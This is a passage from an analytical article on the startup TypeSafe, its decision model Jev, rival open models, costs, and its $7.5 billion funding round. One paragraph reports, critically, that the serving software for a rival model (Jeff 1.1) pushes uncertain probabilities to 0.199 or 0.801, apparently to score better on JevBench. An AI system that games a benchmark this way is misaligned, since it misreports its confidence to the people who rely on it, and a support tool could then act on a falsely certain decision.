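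The results also weaken Almeida's case against chat models. Gemma scored 64.0 on the researchers' test before Google trained it to follow instructions and 78.9 afterward, with the same prompt. LoRA training raised the earlier version's score to only 70.3. Instruction training usually includes some learning from human preferences, the method Almeida blames for unreliable models, yet the chat model was a much better starting point. Gemma was overconfident, as Almeida complains, but temperature scaling brought its calibration score to 87.4, close to Jev's 88.3.

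Training a copy on too narrow a range of examples can still make it worse. *LLM-as-Jev* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to sort requests by purpose became too ready to answer "yes", and its accuracy on JevBench fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. Adding reasoning questions fixed this, but longer training on short texts alone reduced the number of long documents it judged correctly from 23 to 17. The number recovered when the training included long texts. The range of examples mattered more than the amount, and TypeSafe had two years to collect a good range. Any hidden advantage the company has over rivals could well be in this data, but outsiders can't check.

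A product with a higher benchmark score can also be worse in practice. The software that serves Jeff 1.1 moves any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to either 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, probably because JevBench treats uncertain yes-or-no answers as abstentions. But a support desk needs those uncertain answers. If the model estimates a 0.55 probability that a customer needs a reply today, the support desk's program receives 0.801 and may act without asking anyone.

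Undercutting TypeSafe's price is harder. *LLM-as-Jev* estimates that running a 4-billion-parameter model costs $0.046 per million tokens, slightly more than Jev. The model of that size that Geuter and colleagues trained scored 79.3 on their own test, close to Jev's score, but averaged only 85.0% on the seven outside datasets. The larger copies match Jev on those datasets but need more computation.

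Running an open model also makes financial sense only at high volume. The largest Jeff model took 58 milliseconds per decision on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, it can make about 62,000 decisions an hour one at a time. If the processor rents for $3 an hour and is never idle, 1,000 decisions cost about 5 cents, close to Jev's 4 cents, and handling several at once would lower that. A support desk with 10,000 decisions a day would pay $72 a day for a processor that is idle most of the time, compared with about 40 cents for Jev.

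Small customers will therefore usually want another company to run the model, but it doesn't have to be TypeSafe. Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare already run computers for many customers and can have several share a processor. They can also accept a very small profit on decisions if that keeps customers on their other services.

Unlike Jev, open models can reason before answering. When the largest Jeff model's confidence was too low, the software had the original Gemma write a short piece of reasoning and then asked the question again. With reasoning on 16.5% of questions, the score rose from 89.0 to 92.5, and the model wrote an average of 41 tokens per question. Reasoning on half of the questions raised the score only to 94.1 and took about two seconds per decision. Jev's customers can get a similar effect by sending doubtful cases to an LLM, but they have to connect and pay for a second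 model.

Existing customers have some reason to stay. Connecting a program to a rival takes little work, as Willison's plugin shows, but thresholds are harder to move. Deußer and colleagues had to tune theirs separately for each model, using 1,000 labelled examples. They found that the best thresholds for 28 emotion labels had a median of 0.86, well above the obvious choice of 0.5.

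## The October 9 round: terms, reasons and price

When TypeSafe announced its funding round on October 9, OpenAI's competing service had been public for ten days and open to developers for three. Investors still valued TypeSafe, which had just over 20 employees and one product, at $7.5 billion.

### How the price changed during the talks

In late September, TypeSafe was talking to investors about raising $1 billion or more, according to The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost*. Unnamed investors had already made offers. Some of these reportedly valued the company at more than $10 billion, though this is unconfirmed. The round that TypeSafe announced was smaller and cheaper:

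| Stage | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Seed round, led by DCVC | $40 million | about $200 million (unconfirmed) |
| Talks in late September | $1 billion or more | reportedly above $10 billion (unconfirmed) |
| Series A, announced October 9 | $870 million | $7.5 billion |

Offers made during talks usually aren't binding. An investor may name a high price before seeing the company's accounts, then lower it or attach conditions. OpenAI's announcement on September 29 may also have made investors more cautious, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

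The founders may have preferred a particular investor to the highest bid. Selling $870 million of shares at a $10 billion post-money valuation would have left existing shareholders with 91.3% of the company, compared with 88.4% at $7.5 billion. Existing shareholders would still be better off at the lower valuation if the chosen investor made the company worth at least 3.3% more in the long run, for example by helping it hire good people or win large customers.

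TypeSafe's share price may have risen less than its valuation, which has increased 37-fold since the reported seed round. If both valuations are post-money, the company was worth $6.63 billion before the new cash, or 33 times the $200 million seed valuation. Depending on whether each valuation includes the money raised in that round, the share price rose between 28-fold and 38-fold, ignoring any shares issued to employees between the rounds. The seed investors' $40 million would have grown to between $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

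### Who invested

Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, put in the most money, according to 杨 (2026) in *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*, which doesn't give the amount. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, joined TypeSafe's board, as TypeSafe AI disclosed in the same footnote as the price. Boards typically appoint the chief executive and approve major steps such as selling the company. The seat gives Casado a vote and access to revenue figures that TypeSafe doesn't publish. His power depends on the size of the board and any veto rights the investors negotiated.

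The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the announcement along with Jennifer Li, Sarah Wang and Casado, according to a list of recent investments shown beside a16z's *investing in relace*. The other four investments on that list have one to three names each, and neither founder is among them, so the firm probably considers TypeSafe an unusually important investment.

杨 notes that a16z had already invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI. With stakes in both TypeSafe and OpenAI, a16z can profit if decision models become common, whichever company sells more of them, so its investment in TypeSafe isn't purely a bet on TypeSafe beating OpenAI.

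### When the round closed

TypeSafe announced the round on October 9, but investors may have signed and paid earlier or later. Deutscher writes in her headline that TypeSafe closed the round, and 潘 also treats it as complete, but neither gives a separate closing date. Venture rounds can have several closings, with the lead investor paying first and others buying shares over the following weeks.

The deal may still have been open. On October 13, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 carried a one-line report, *Andreessen Horowitz洽谈在初创公司TypeSafe AI的融资中扩大股票供应* (2026), that a16z was in talks to increase the supply of shares in TypeSafe's round. The report doesn't give an amount or specify whether the shares would be new or existing.

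If TypeSafe issues new shares, it gets more money and everyone else's percentage falls. Another $130 million, for example, would bring the round to $1 billion and reduce a 10% holding to about 9.8%. If employees or early investors sell shares they already own, TypeSafe receives nothing and other shareholders keep the same percentages.

American companies that raise money privately often file a notice called Form D with the securities regulator within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the date of that sale, so a filing by TypeSafe would show when investors first committed to the round. Some start-ups rely on exemptions that don't require the form.

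### What $870 million buys

The investors' combined stake depends on whether the $7.5 billion includes their money:

post-money: 870 / 7,500 = 11.6%

pre-money: 870 / (7,500 + 870) = 10.4%

Neither TypeSafe nor the press reports specify which applies. Start-ups often announce the post-money figure because it is larger, which makes 11.6% somewhat more likely. Both percentages include the shares DCVC bought in this round but not its shares from the seed round.

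Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them get their money back from a sale before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If another company later bought TypeSafe for $2 billion, an 11.6% stake in ordinary shares would bring the new investors $232 million, a loss of nearly three quarters. With standard preferred shares, they would get back the full $870 million. They would lose money only if the sale price fell below about $910 million, assuming the seed investors' $40 million ranks equally with theirs.

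TypeSafe hasn't disclosed whether its investors have this protection, but it would be normal. If they do, the $7.5 billion valuation overstates what the company is worth, because it prices every share like the newest ones, which are safer. An employee with ordinary shares could end up with much less than the valuation implies.

### What the traffic would earn

TypeSafe declines to publish its revenue, so outsiders have to estimate it from the company's claim that Jev processes trillions of tokens a day. With *T* trillion tokens a day and a price of *c* dollars per million:

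yearly revenue = *T* × 1,000,000 × *c* × 365

The table uses Jev's launch price of $0.042 and, for comparison, the $0.10 that OpenAI charges for uncached input:

| Tokens a day | Price per million | Yearly revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $0.042 | $15 million | 490 |
| 5 trillion | $0.042 | $77 million | 98 |
| 1 trillion | $0.10 | $37 million | 205 |
| 5 trillion | $0.10 | $183 million | 41 |

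These estimates assume that customers pay full price for every token, traffic stays the same all year and TypeSafe has no other income. Free credit and bulk discounts would lower the revenue, while growth or paid support contracts would raise it. "Trillions" implies at least two, so one trillion is probably too low if the company's claim is accurate. Two trillion would bring in $31 million at the launch price, and the valuation would be about 245 times that.

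The estimates also help to test TypeSafe's claim that it makes a profit after operating costs. If it has 20 employees who each cost $1 million a year, a reasonable figure for AI researchers, the staff cost $20 million. Revenue from one trillion tokens a day wouldn't cover that, even before the cost of computing. Revenue from five trillion would leave $57 million for computing and everything else. So if "operating costs" includes salaries, either the traffic is well above one trillion tokens a day or TypeSafe has income from something other than tokens.

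TypeSafe would need annual revenue of $375 million for its valuation to equal 20 times revenue, which is still a high ratio for a software company. At the launch price, that would take about 24 trillion tokens a day. At 950 tokens per decision, Jev would make 26 billion decisions a day, or about three for every person on Earth.

### Other large AI rounds

Investors have paid higher prices for less developed companies. Thinking Machines, for example, had no product when it raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, in a round that Andreessen Horowitz also led.

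Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, is the better comparison for a company with paying customers. Its valuation rose from $400 million when a16z first invested in 2024 to $29.3 billion in November 2025, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Makes A $3 Billion Bet Against The AI Bubble*. The company said at the time of the November round that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, so investors paid at most about 29 times annualised revenue.

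Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies and has its own decision model, was reportedly about to raise $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*). Its valuation in June was $13 billion. In a two-price round, some investors pay less per share than others, so the headline valuation can exceed the one implied by the average share price. For instance, if half of a $2 billion round came in at a $20 billion valuation and half at $30 billion, the average share price would imply a valuation of $24 billion.

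| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation | State of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | about $2 billion | $12 billion | no announced product |
| Cursor | November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $29.3 billion | over $1 billion in annualised revenue |
| TypeSafe | October 2026 | $870 million | $7.5 billion | product 24 days old, revenue undisclosed |
| Baseten | November 2026 (reported) | $2 billion | up to $30 billion | $13 billion valuation in June |

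TypeSafe's round is the smallest of these and has the lowest valuation. Its supplier Modal Labs was discussing a round at a valuation of about $15 billion, twice TypeSafe's $7.5 billion. TypeSafe's valuation therefore isn't extraordinary by the standards of AI funding in 2025 and 2026, but the comparison doesn't rule out that investors are overpaying for all of these companies.

### Casado's case: unmet demand and another Cursor

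According to 潘, Casado explained the investment by saying that the industry already had a "Jev-shaped" gap. Developers kept telling him that Jev did what they had always been trying to do but had done badly. Calçado's account of Outropy, the start-up that built most of its features on one improvised classifier, independently supports this. The very large number of people who tried Jev in September is also consistent with it.

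According to a16z's summary of a podcast episode with Almeida, Horowitz and Casado asked why there is so little automation when AI has become so capable. Almeida's usual answer is unreliability. He told TechCrunch that a model that is Einstein 95% of the time and Mr Bean the other 5% is worthless for automation. If he is right, and Jev fixes the problem, its market includes all the routine decisions that companies still leave to people and is vastly larger than current spending on classifiers.

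But demand for decision models doesn't guarantee demand for Jev. OpenAI filled much of the same gap within weeks, using a model it already had. Tests so far haven't found that the typed format makes a model more accurate, and in the broadest comparison Jev was about as well calibrated as an ordinary open model. TypeSafe identified the gap first, but its value to investors depends on what it can earn once other companies sell similar products.

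Casado answers partly by comparing TypeSafe with Cursor. Cursor made it easier for developers to produce more software, and he expects TypeSafe to help them build better software at a lower cost. The comparison is quite a good answer to the worry about large rivals, because Cursor grew while OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling coding tools, and SpaceX still bought it for $60 billion in 2026.

A programmer who uses Cursor, however, has it open all day, gets used to how it works and pays a subscription, while Jev runs inside other companies' software. The people whose support messages it sorts don't know it is there, so a company can replace it without anyone outside the engineering team noticing. The engineers will have to test their thresholds again, which takes real work but would not delay a large customer's departure for long.

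### What a16z's record says about the price

Casado has an impressive record with this kind of company. He leads a16z's infrastructure practice, which invests in the tools and services that developers build on. According to Newcomer's *The Week In Short*, he oversaw the investment terms for Cursor and the model gateway OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy for around $8 billion. Newcomer puts a16z's combined proceeds from the two companies at more than $8 billion on about $320 million invested, a return of at least 25 times. Many investors, however, credit his colleague Matt Bornstein with first leading the Cursor deal.

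OpenRouter's sale weakens one objection to TypeSafe's price. A buyer agreed to pay more for OpenRouter than investors paid for TypeSafe, even though OpenRouter's main service, passing requests to other companies' models, seems easy to copy. Developers who already use a service can be worth a lot to a larger company with other things to sell them.

But the return on Cursor depended heavily on the entry price. An increase from $400 million to $60 billion is 150-fold, while an increase from $7.5 billion to $60 billion is eightfold. TypeSafe would need to be worth about $188 billion to repeat the 25-fold return from its October price. Among TypeSafe's investors, DCVC is in the position that a16z had with Cursor in 2024.

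An eightfold gain would still be excellent, so how likely does it have to be? Suppose, as a crude simplification, that TypeSafe either sells for $60 billion in four years or becomes worthless. If investors want an average return of 20% a year, they need their money to grow by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. Suppose also that later funding rounds reduce their percentage by a fifth. The smallest chance of success that justifies the price is then:

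7.5 × 2.07 / (60 × 0.8) ≈ 32%

Without the required return or the dilution, the necessary chance would be 12.5%. Preferred shares also lower it, because the investors would recover some or all of their money from a middling sale. Still, about one in three is a high chance for a month-old product, and $60 billion is one of the largest prices anyone has paid for a start-up. Horowitz says it is too early to judge the fund behind a16z's infrastructure bets.

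### Cheap tokens and heavy users

The sceptics' simplest argument is that Jev's price is low. Almeida expects the price to fall further, and if it halves, traffic has to double to keep revenue level. 潘 thinks competition over cost is good for TypeSafe because companies want cheaper AI. But that competition, from OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Chinese open models, also limits what TypeSafe can charge.

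Investors can reply that a low price creates new uses. An agent that checks each of its 200 steps with a 434-token request uses 87,000 tokens per task, at a cost of about a third of a cent. A company that runs a million such tasks a day would pay TypeSafe about $1.3 million a year, and about 280 such companies would bring in the $375 million. No developer would have paid for so many checks at the prices of a large LLM, so past spending on classification is a poor guide to how big this market can get.

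The weak point of this reply is that it relies on the customers who can most easily leave. TypeSafe needs enormous volumes to justify its valuation, but a company with a million agent tasks a day has reason to consider running an open model itself. Unlike a small support desk, it can keep its own processors busy, and it probably has engineers who can run the model. Amazon ran an open model on its own processors for its internal ticketing system.

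For the investors to be right, TypeSafe therefore has to sell something that a free model and a rented processor don't provide. This could be better judgement on difficult cases, probabilities that stay accurate on each company's own data, or the controls and guarantees that large businesses require. Any of these could support a price above a fraction of a cent per decision. If a person would otherwise spend 50 cents checking a message, a service that reliably makes the check unnecessary could charge one cent and save the customer 49 cents. That one cent would be 250 times Jev's price for 950 tokens. But so far TypeSafe has priced Jev as if customers were buying computation, and OpenAI's price makes it hard to charge much more for the same sort of answer.

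### Whether early users stay

Cawley reports that traffic to AI models in general halves every six weeks. If Jev's traffic fell at that rate, TypeSafe would have to replace about 11% of it with new business every week to keep it level, which few companies can do for long.

That figure probably makes TypeSafe's position look worse than it is. A developer who moves from Jev 1.13 to Jev 1.14 leaves the old model but remains a customer. Much of the turnover in Vercel's data may come from such upgrades, since AI companies often release new versions and encourage users to switch. Customer retention across the whole company matters for the valuation, and TypeSafe could easily show it by publishing how much its September customers were spending in November.

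Its investors may have seen early numbers like these in private, but they can't have seen many. The round was announced only 24 days after the launch, too soon to know whether customers would renew even a monthly contract. They had to judge retention mostly from the product and the people behind it. In that respect the round resembles an early-stage investment in a team, at a price that venture firms normally pay for proven companies.

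TypeSafe has just over 20 employees, so the valuation comes to around $350 million per person. According to 潘, the researchers came from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and their small number keeps costs low. It also leaves few people to answer support requests, pass security reviews and keep a heavily used service running. This will matter more to customers who want to put Jev in charge of refunds than it did to developers who tried it over a weekend.

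### What the money is for

潘 reports that TypeSafe will spend the money on wider deployment, hiring and more computing power. Deutscher adds that the round will fund more System One models. TypeSafe also promises developers whatever else they need to build "smart software", which suggests it wants to sell more than access to a model. According to 杨, Almeida told Bloomberg that updates would follow within months. He presented them as part of an effort to win back the trust of customers who had heard too many exaggerated promises about AI.

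Most of the $870 million will probably go on computing, because it is hard to spend that much on people. Hiring 200 employees at $500,000 each would cost TypeSafe $100 million a year. Renting 10,000 data-centre processors around the clock at $3 an hour each would cost another $263 million a year. At that rate the money would last about two years and five months without any revenue. A company with just over 20 staff and a small, profitable service would need far less, so the size of the round makes sense mainly if TypeSafe plans to train much larger models or expects traffic to grow many times over.

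TypeSafe released version 1.14 of Jev five days after the announcement, so it must have done most of the work on that version before it had the new money. TypeSafe is private and doesn't have to publish accounts, so its customers will see the effects of the spending mainly through new models and a more dependable service.
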